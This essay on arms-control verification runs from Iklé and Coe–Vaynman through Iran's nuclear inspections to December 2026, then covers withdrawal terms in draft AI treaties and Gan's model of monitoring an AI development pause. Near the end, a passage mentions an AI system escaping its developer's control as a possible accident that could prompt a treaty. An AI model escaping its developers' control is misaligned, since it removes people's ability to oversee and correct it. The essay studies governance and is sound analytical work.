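Early detection also achieves little if nobody responds. Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He followed this in January 1961 with an article titled "After Detection—What?".

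Suppose a violation is worth *G* to a state if nobody notices, and costs it *L* if somebody does. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay as long as

*d × L ≥ (1 − d) × G*, or *d ≥ G / (G + L)*

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 5, inspectors need to catch at least 67% of violations. If *L* is zero, even a 99% chance of detection is not enough.

Iklé thought *L* would often be close to zero. The injured state might rearm only enough to restore the old balance, which would leave a cheat no worse off than before the treaty. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, reports that Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, a government would have to do more than restore the balance, which would mean spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. Iklé doubted that governments would keep this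 up, because they usually have other plans that a confrontation would upset.

Roberts adds that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, defend the North Korean inspections for exposing the cheating and making a global response legitimate, though the inspections could not stop North Korea from leaving the treaty or building weapons. In the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, the United States had years to respond but failed to get the missile removed.

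### How much a state can afford to show

If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, secret cheating would be almost impossible. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to this. In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. Without a deal, the first state arms in secret, and the second may respond with an arms race, sanctions or an attack. Both would be better off if the first promised not to arm in return for better terms.

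An arms control deal has to meet two requirements. Inspections must make detection likely enough that cheating is not worthwhile, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They also must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal, which is the security requirement. For example, a visit that confirms a base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to bomb it.

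The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, because the first state could keep opening its sites until detection was likely enough.

The formula above gives the lowest acceptable chance of detection, *d*. For a rough upper limit, suppose better inspections also expose more targets, so that an attack gains the watching state 12 × *d* and loses it 10. It will not attack as long as *d* is below 10/12, or 83%. Any chance of detection between 67% and 83% then satisfies both sides.

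A security shock can change both limits. If the inspected state becomes frightened, it may value the banned weapon at 15 instead of 10. A rival that becomes more willing to fight may put the cost of an attack at 7.

| Situation | Lowest *d* that deters cheating | Highest *d* that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 67% | 83% | Yes |
| The weapon is worth more | 75% | 83% | Yes, with more inspections |
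| The rival is readier to attack | 67% | 58% | No |
| Both changes together | 75% | 58% | No |

More inspections can offset a stronger temptation to cheat, up to a point. But they make a fear of attack worse, because the inspected state is asked to show more to the country it is afraid of.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to search his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam himself. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places of this kind. American officials mostly concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons.

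Coe and Vaynman think that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The final round of inspections makes that doubtful. From November 2002 Iraq let inspectors into its palaces, and they found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded in March 2003. The inspectors had been back for less than four months and still had complaints about Iraqi cooperation, so this was not a full test. But once a government has decided to attack, inspectors may not be able to find anything that would change its mind.

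States can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing limits they can check from outside. The naval powers of the 1920s relied on spies and newspapers, since nobody could hide a battleship under construction for long. Better technology does not always help, because new sensors that improve monitoring also improve spying, as Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021).

Another solution is to design inspections that reveal less. For the INF Treaty, the Americans dropped their demand to inspect any site and devised a sensor for the gate of one Soviet missile factory. It could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without exposing the design of the permitted ones. In March 1990, the Soviet Union blocked the scans for ten days, until the Americans changed their procedures.

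Inspections can also clear a rival. In 1987 American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. President Reagan sided with those that thought it had. In 1988 Americans took measurements at the Soviet test site, and in 1990 the United States withdrew the charge. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, thinks politics had influenced the accusation. If he is right, the on-site measurements corrected a mistake that was easier to make without them.

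### Iran: a year to respond

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal was a political commitment, but Iran also had binding obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires it to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear material. The Obama administration wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 28 kilograms enriched to 90%. Before the deal, American officials thought Iran would need two or three months.

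Centrifuges enrich uranium by separating the rare form that bombs need from the common one. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The breakout time is roughly

*time = work still needed / (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)*

Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work. The deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms of a uranium compound enriched to 3.67%, which would have saved it about 1,000 of those units. It also limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type, each of which does about 0.9 units a year. Iran would therefore have needed 4,400 / (5,060 × 0.9), or 0.97 years, to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

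| Date | Uranium on hand | Work still needed | Centrifuges assumed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | Several tonnes at low enrichment | 1,500 | 10,000 | 2 months |
| Under the deal | 300 kg at 3.67% | 4,400 | 5,060 | 1 year |
| June 2025 | 440.9 kg at 60% | 60 | 5,060 | 5 days |

The last row keeps the deal's number of centrifuges for comparison, although Iran had more and better ones by 2025. By then Iran had done about 99% of the enrichment work. A real breakout would have taken somewhat longer, because operators have to rearrange the centrifuges, and turning the uranium into a weapon would have added months. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken estimated that Iran would need one or two weeks to produce the uranium.

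A year's breakout time would have given governments months to act after inspectors noticed. If breakout takes a week, governments have very little time even if inspectors notice on the first day. Iran had removed most of that time by enriching uranium in plain view of the inspectors.

The deal's inspections were strict at reactors and centrifuge plants and much weaker at military bases. Coe and Vaynman would expect this, because access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future war.

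### How Iran cut its inspections

President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. He objected mainly to things that inspections could not fix, such as limits that would expire after ten or fifteen years, Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups.

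| Shock | What Iran did about inspections |
|---|---|
| American exit and sanctions, 2018 | Kept the inspections, but began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 |
| Killing of a leading nuclear scientist, November 2020 | Passed a law that ended the deal's extra inspections in February 2021 |
| Attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, June 2021 | Kept the agency from replacing its cameras there until December |
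| Israeli and American air strikes, June 2025 | Suspended cooperation with the agency |
| Return of UN sanctions, September 2025 | Abandoned a new agreement on restoring access |
| War from February 2026 | Allowed a visit to one power station, but to none of the bombed sites |

Iran kept admitting inspectors after a severe economic shock and restricted them after physical attacks, much as the model predicts. But it removed 27 cameras in June 2022, when the agency's board had only criticised it, so it sometimes cut access to gain leverage.

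On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is.

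After the United States joined the strikes on 22 June, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

In August Britain, France and Germany started a procedure in the 2015 deal that would restore UN sanctions within a month and that no country could veto. They offered to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on 9 September on a way to resume inspections, but the Europeans thought this was too little. The sanctions returned at the end of the month, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement dead. Iklé had wanted violators to face real penalties, but in this case the penalty also took away the agency's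 best chance of getting back in.

### The position in December 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September, but not the bombed sites. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that American aircraft were still striking Iranian targets in mid-November.

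On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. It had put off this step three times since finding Iran in breach, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against and can veto any new penalty, so the referral is unlikely to have much effect.

The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. More than 200 kilograms probably remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but nobody outside Iran can check. In its November report, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This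 uncertainty does not show that Iran is building a bomb.

Iranian lawmakers have pushed to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March they submitted a bill that would also repeal the law implementing the 2015 nuclear deal, although parliament was not meeting because of the war, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill reached parliament's presiding board in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By early December Iran had not given notice of withdrawal.

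Iran has passed up several occasions to leave the NPT. In January 2020 its foreign minister threatened to withdraw if the Europeans took the dispute to the Security Council. Since then UN sanctions have returned, the IAEA board has reported Iran to the council, and talks under two American presidents have failed. Iran probably sees little to gain from a formal exit. It can already keep inspectors out while remaining a member, and by giving the required three months' notice it would warn its enemies that it might be about to build a bomb.

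### Two readings of Iran

Many Iranian politicians conclude that inspections failed to protect a country that accepted them. Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for parliament's national security committee, said that the treaty had neither protected Iran from nuclear powers nor prevented repeated strikes, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the agency probably wanted access to judge how well American weapons had worked, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported. A thorough inspection of a bombed site would reveal this whatever the agency's motives.

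Iran has gone further and accused Grossi of passing secrets to its enemies, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. The attackers hardly needed inspectors to find the main sites, because Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002 and Fordo since 2009. The treaty never promised its members protection from attack. Iran had also enriched uranium far beyond the level power stations use, which gave its enemies a reason for alarm that most inspected countries do not give.

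Western governments and Iran's critics draw the opposite lesson, that Iran and its neighbours became less secure as inspectors lost access. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a hostile editorial, calls transparency "the surest protection against attack". The early years of the deal partly support this. From January 2016 to May 2018, Iran was under its strictest inspections and had a breakout time of about a year, and nobody bombed its nuclear sites.

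In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed declared Iranian nuclear plants that inspectors had still been visiting. The world knew from the inspectors' reports how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran held. Accurate inspections can reassure a rival if a state would need a year to make enough material for a bomb, but alarm it if the state would need only a week. So I think the limits on enrichment did more than the inspections to keep the peace before 2018, although inspectors had to confirm that Iran was obeying the limits.

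Israeli and American records could help decide between the two readings. If leaders attacked because of what the inspectors had reported, more access would probably not have prevented the war, but it might have helped if they were acting on fears about hidden sites.

### Which inspections survive a shock

Inspections often stop before a state formally leaves or suspends a treaty, as they did in North Korea and under New START. A government can bar inspectors in a day, without a notice period, and later offer to readmit them in exchange for concessions. Writing more verification measures into a treaty does not prevent this, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no sign that it made signatories more willing to ratify.

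The INF inspections lasted because relations were improving and each side had already limited what the other could see. Monitoring from outside a country's territory is also more likely to survive. Grossi could tell the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair Iran's damaged plants since June 2025. Satellites can readily detect construction, but they cannot count uranium in canisters that a few trucks could carry away.

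Stricter inspections and a longer breakout time can keep a treaty going through a shock if a state is mainly tempted to cheat, but a state that mainly fears attack first needs some assurance that openness will not be used against it. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, including after their 1999 war. The lists reveal much less than inspections would, which presumably makes the exchange easier to continue.

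Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in gradual technical steps. If the United States and Israel credibly promised not to bomb the sites inspectors visit, Iran would lose its best reason for refusing, and its response would show whether fear of attack was the real obstacle.

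## Draft AI agreements: what they say about leaving

By December 2026 no country had accepted a binding international limit on how powerful an AI system it may build. The closest thing to an AI treaty is a Framework Convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

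The convention is not yet in force. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify it first. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. China has not signed.

Even in force, the Council of Europe's AI convention would do little to restrain an arms race. It excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security (Council of Europe, 2024). It also exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use, which would cover much of the work on new frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The European Commission (2025) traces the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's own Statute, so the negotiators had little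 choice about it.

A member may leave the convention at any time without giving a reason. Its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so leaving takes between three and four months. A security shock would give few governments a reason to leave, since the convention does not cover their military AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly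 where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored.

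Bessent added that the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

None of these understandings limits the development of AI, and either government could stop taking part without giving notice. The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963, but the test ban treaty signed soon after the hotline agreement followed five years of negotiations. The United States and China have announced no negotiations on limiting AI, although their leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech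 disputes linger*.

### Two proposals

Limits on frontier AI therefore exist only in proposals. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

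Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The coalition would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and ban research that makes training much more efficient. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, which are high-end Nvidia chips, outside a monitored site.

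The MIRI treaty would last indefinitely. Its supreme-interests clause copies the wording of the nuclear treaties, but its conditions for leaving are far harsher. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping the others certify that it could no longer train or run dangerous AI. It would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable.

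A state that left would still be subject to what the draft calls Protective Actions if credible evidence showed it was trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, and the draft says members should use them only as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions for leaving go beyond the precedents they could readily find.

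The draft is vague about what would happen if one of the two leading powers left. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, must approve where a departing country's chips go. A departing superpower might help decide where its own chips go until its notice period ended. A shorter version, *Article XV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, avoids this by giving the task to a new international agency.

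Finke proposes terms but not a full treaty text. In this scenario, the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used to train any one AI, while some non-members keep a weaker but real ability to develop frontier models. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would cover preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also leave early because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

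| Text | Status in December 2026 | Duration | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Duties of a leaving state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not in force | No end date | None required | 3 to 4 months | None |
| MIRI draft | Proposal | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 12 months | Give up AI chips and show that it cannot build dangerous AI |
| Finke's terms | Proposal | 5 years, plus 2 by agreement | Extraordinary events | 4 months | None specified |

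### Why four months

Finke chose the notice period by imagining the event most likely to make a member leave. In this scenario, a non-member that was far behind acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Once the data centre is running, the non-member will be roughly level with the leading members, so those members need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead.

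The fastest planned construction time for a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, was 12 months. Finke used the shorter figure of about four months, the fastest time in which a frontier data centre had been completed.

This leaves out the time members need to notice the building site and decide what to do. If each step took a month, they would give notice two months after construction starts.

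| Notice period | When members are free | If the data centre takes 4 months | If it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Month 5 | 1 month late | 7 months early |
| 4 months, Finke | Month 6 | 2 months late | 6 months early |
| 12 months, MIRI draft | Month 14 | 10 months late | 2 months late |

Being two months late might not matter much, because the non-member would still have to train its model, and a training run at the cap would only match what members were already allowed to do. Four months may also be too cautious. Finke assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent a non-member's build-up, but if they tracked chip sales, they might learn of it before construction began. However, data centres may become quicker to build.

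Scher and colleagues want members to stop a non-member rather than race it, first by denying it chips, then with sanctions, and by force if all else fails. A year's notice would be much too slow for members who wanted to race, but it protects the states that stay by giving them time to see the leaver's chips removed. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence if existing chips and the chip supply chain were gone.

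The right notice period depends on whether members could stop a non-member. Export controls might work while only a few companies can make advanced chips. Using force is legally doubtful because a state that never joined has not consented to it. The MIRI draft appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but it is hard to describe a data centre under construction as an armed attack.

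Both notice periods also suit a threat that members can watch being built, but a better training method could arrive with far less warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A non-member that found something similar could run it on chips it already had. The MIRI draft would ban such research to prevent this, but the ban would be hard to enforce in a country that had not signed.

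### Could a treaty do without an exit?

If only members could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Members would then have no outside competitor to catch up with, so the clause would only give them a way to abandon the agreement.

That condition might not hold for five years. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States and China halted AI development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They also cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 over five years. A country that could not afford a frontier model when the treaty was signed might be able to afford one well before it expired, unless the treaty also stopped the research behind this trend, which Finke's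 cap on computing power would not do.

Finke suggests that if a non-member gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, the members could probably leave under the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances. I doubt it, because a rival's progress, like most security shocks, would fail the rule's tests. It would not change what the cap requires of the members, and negotiators who left out an exit clause because they saw no capable non-member would have foreseen that one might emerge.

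Members would have a better legal case if one of them cheated. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a state can suspend its own obligations if another member's serious breach radically changes the position of every party. But it would first have to show the breach, which could take years, as the American dispute with Russia over the 9M729 missile did.

The Washington Naval Treaty, which Finke cites as a precedent for omitting a withdrawal clause, allowed states to end it from a fixed date, as Japan did. It is better evidence for a fixed term than for a ban on leaving. Finke's agreement would also have a fixed term. Giving up the right to leave for five years, or seven if a state agreed to the extension, is much easier to accept than giving it up permanently.

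### Would a great power sign?

Many people would expect the United States and China to refuse any treaty they could not leave. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START limited only weapons that Washington and Moscow understood well, yet all three let either side withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

Finke thinks leaders would care less about sovereignty if they believed more strongly in the danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and Finke argues that this kind of fear led states to accept international nuclear inspections. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires those inspections only of members without nuclear weapons. The great powers exempted themselves, and every member kept a right to leave. This precedent shows that frightened great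 powers will support strict limits on others, but not that they will accept such limits themselves.

The MIRI draft keeps a right to leave, but a state that used it would have little to gain because it would lose its AI infrastructure and risk countermeasures. Scher and colleagues argue that such barriers are necessary because one country's exit to pursue superintelligence might lead others to follow. They concede that penalties did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons.

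They therefore list stronger measures that states could add. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut the centres down. New AI chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. States could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty.

These measures would make leaving less attractive, but they might also put states off signing. In the earlier example of exit as insurance, a treaty was worth 4 to a state in ordinary times, there was a 20% chance of a damaging shock, and leaving after the shock cost 2. Joining was then worth 2.8. Suppose that leaving also costs the state chips worth 15. The value of joining becomes

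*0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−17) = 3.2 − 3.4 = −0.2*

If staying out is worth 0, the state no longer signs. But if its leaders think an unrestrained AI race is dangerous enough to be worth −10, they sign anyway. The MIRI researchers give essentially this answer to doubts that any government would accept their terms. They say that the United States and China were not worried enough in mid-2025 but would be if their leaders understood the risk. Trump wanted to leave the subject where it was, which suggests that he, at least, was not yet persuaded in September 2026.

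The countermeasures would also be less credible against a great power, because few governments would bomb data centres in a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Shutdown switches would be more credible, but they could make an unrelated crisis worse. In a confrontation over Taiwan, each side might fear that the other was about to disable computers that its own banks, hospitals and armed forces relied on. Each would then have a strong reason to remove the switches. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in weapons inspections.

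Harsh terms for leaving may also discourage honesty. A state that wanted to build superintelligence would be foolish to give notice of withdrawal under the MIRI draft, because it would then have to surrender the chips it needed. It would do better to stay in the treaty and either hide its work or, as Iran has done, bar inspectors.

### Cheating and disasters

Under the MIRI draft, a state accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. But the council must approve inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

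The accuser could then give a year's notice and begin dismantling its own AI infrastructure, which would be a strange response to a rival's cheating. It could also invoke Protective Actions immediately, so the draft makes sabotage or attack a much faster remedy than leaving. Under Finke's terms, the accuser could leave in four months without attacking anyone, although the agreement would probably collapse if the accuser were a leading power. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

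An AI disaster could instead make states readier to sign. After the Cuban missile crisis, governments turned to proposals that diplomats had already worked out, and the MIRI researchers want a text ready for a similar moment. The comparison works best for an accident, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, that convinces both governments it could happen to them too, because they would then have a common danger to limit.

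A disaster that looked like a rival's attack would be more likely to speed up the race. Bessent has already argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. Deliberate harm also seems to be more common than accidents. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. The count doesn't measure how serious the incidents were, but malicious incidents give governments more reason to strengthen their defences than to limit their own training runs.

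Much would therefore depend on what each government believed in the first few days. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up could help if it let them quickly tell whether they were dealing with an accident or an attack.

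## AI models: how long a pause leaves states time to respond

The proposed notice periods depend on how quickly an outsider could catch up, but members of an AI agreement can also threaten each other. If two rivals pause AI development and one secretly resumes, the other has to find out and respond before it falls behind. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much time it would have to do so. In the model, that time shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both sides have complied until then.

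Gan wrote the model partly to test Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040.

### Why the window shrinks

In the model, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower. Both stop making their AI more capable but keep installing chips, which doubles their computing power every six months. Then the follower secretly resumes. At first, 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader's discoveries and the rest from its own research. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so progress from copying slows as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up.

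If the follower waits a year before cheating, the gap is the same, but the follower has four times as much computing power. Gan assumes this doubles the speed of the follower's own research. It doesn't speed up the copying, so the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months instead of halving. After a two-year wait, it is 5.74 months. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example.

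A government that watched only the gap between the two countries' models would see no change during those two years.

### What deterrence costs

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch it in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.0. Let *q* be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

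*q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5*, or *q ≥ 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%*

Inspectors have less time to reach that 32% when the window is shorter, so they have to look harder. In the model, findings arrive at random at a rate of *m* per month, and the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% takes *m* = 0.383/*w*. Each unit of *m* costs each country 27, so the bill is

*27 × 0.383 / w ≈ 10.34 / w*

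Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so cooperation is possible only if the monitoring burden, 10.34/*w*, is at most 1.5. This requires a window *w* of at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.50 | Yes |
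| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.89 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Only just |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.50 | No |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would think the inspections worthwhile. The agreement may fail even before month 18.9, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
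|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough. The length of the pause, 36 months in the example, then sets the limit at 31.8 months, because after that a cheating follower could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement needs a window of 13.79 months but has only 12 on the first day.

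Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable. The follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this. In Gan's illustration, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and each country will pay more for monitoring.

States have less time to respond when rivals are more alike. A follower that relies on copying slows down as it nears the leader, but one with plenty of chips can keep advancing through its own research. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too expensive from the start unless monitoring gets cheaper.

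If the two are also equally capable, whichever one cheats is ahead as soon as it starts. The agreement can then work only if a small lead is not decisive. It can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes as much progress as an unrestrained developer would make in its first 12 months, but it can never hold if six months' worth is enough.

### How much to trust the date

The payoffs for survival and for control of AI are chosen inputs, and Gan says no evidence guides their values. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

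The standard for success is also low, because with just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable on average, a secret advance still succeeds 68% of the time. Lowering that chance to 10%, as a government might want, would cost about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

The model includes the resources that inspections use, but not the military secrets they might expose, which Coe and Vaynman found to be a main obstacle to arms control. If each country lost another 0.3 from this exposure (an invented figure), only 1.2 would be left for monitoring, the critical window would lengthen to 8.6 months, and the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to about month 12. The real effect could be worse, because more intensive inspections would probably expose more secrets.

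The model may also be too pessimistic because it assumes that a country has lost its position once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6, because it does research much faster than the follower.

The cheating country can also use growing computing power. It could do this in its declared data centres, where inspectors should notice quickly. A hidden project would be harder to find, but its chip supply would stop growing if inspectors tracked every new chip. Plan A deliberately lets declared computing power grow, on the theory that algorithms leak to secret projects but chips do not, according to the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. Governments could also stop computing power from growing by capping chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and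 Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would impose such a cap.

### A breakthrough or a hidden stockpile

Both governments can plan for steady chip growth because it is slow, but a security shock would suddenly change how much time they have. In Gan's model, the follower's computing power doubles every six months, so finding out that it already has twice as much as expected moves the last workable date for an agreement from month 18.9 to month 12.9. If the follower has four times as much, the date moves to month 6.9.

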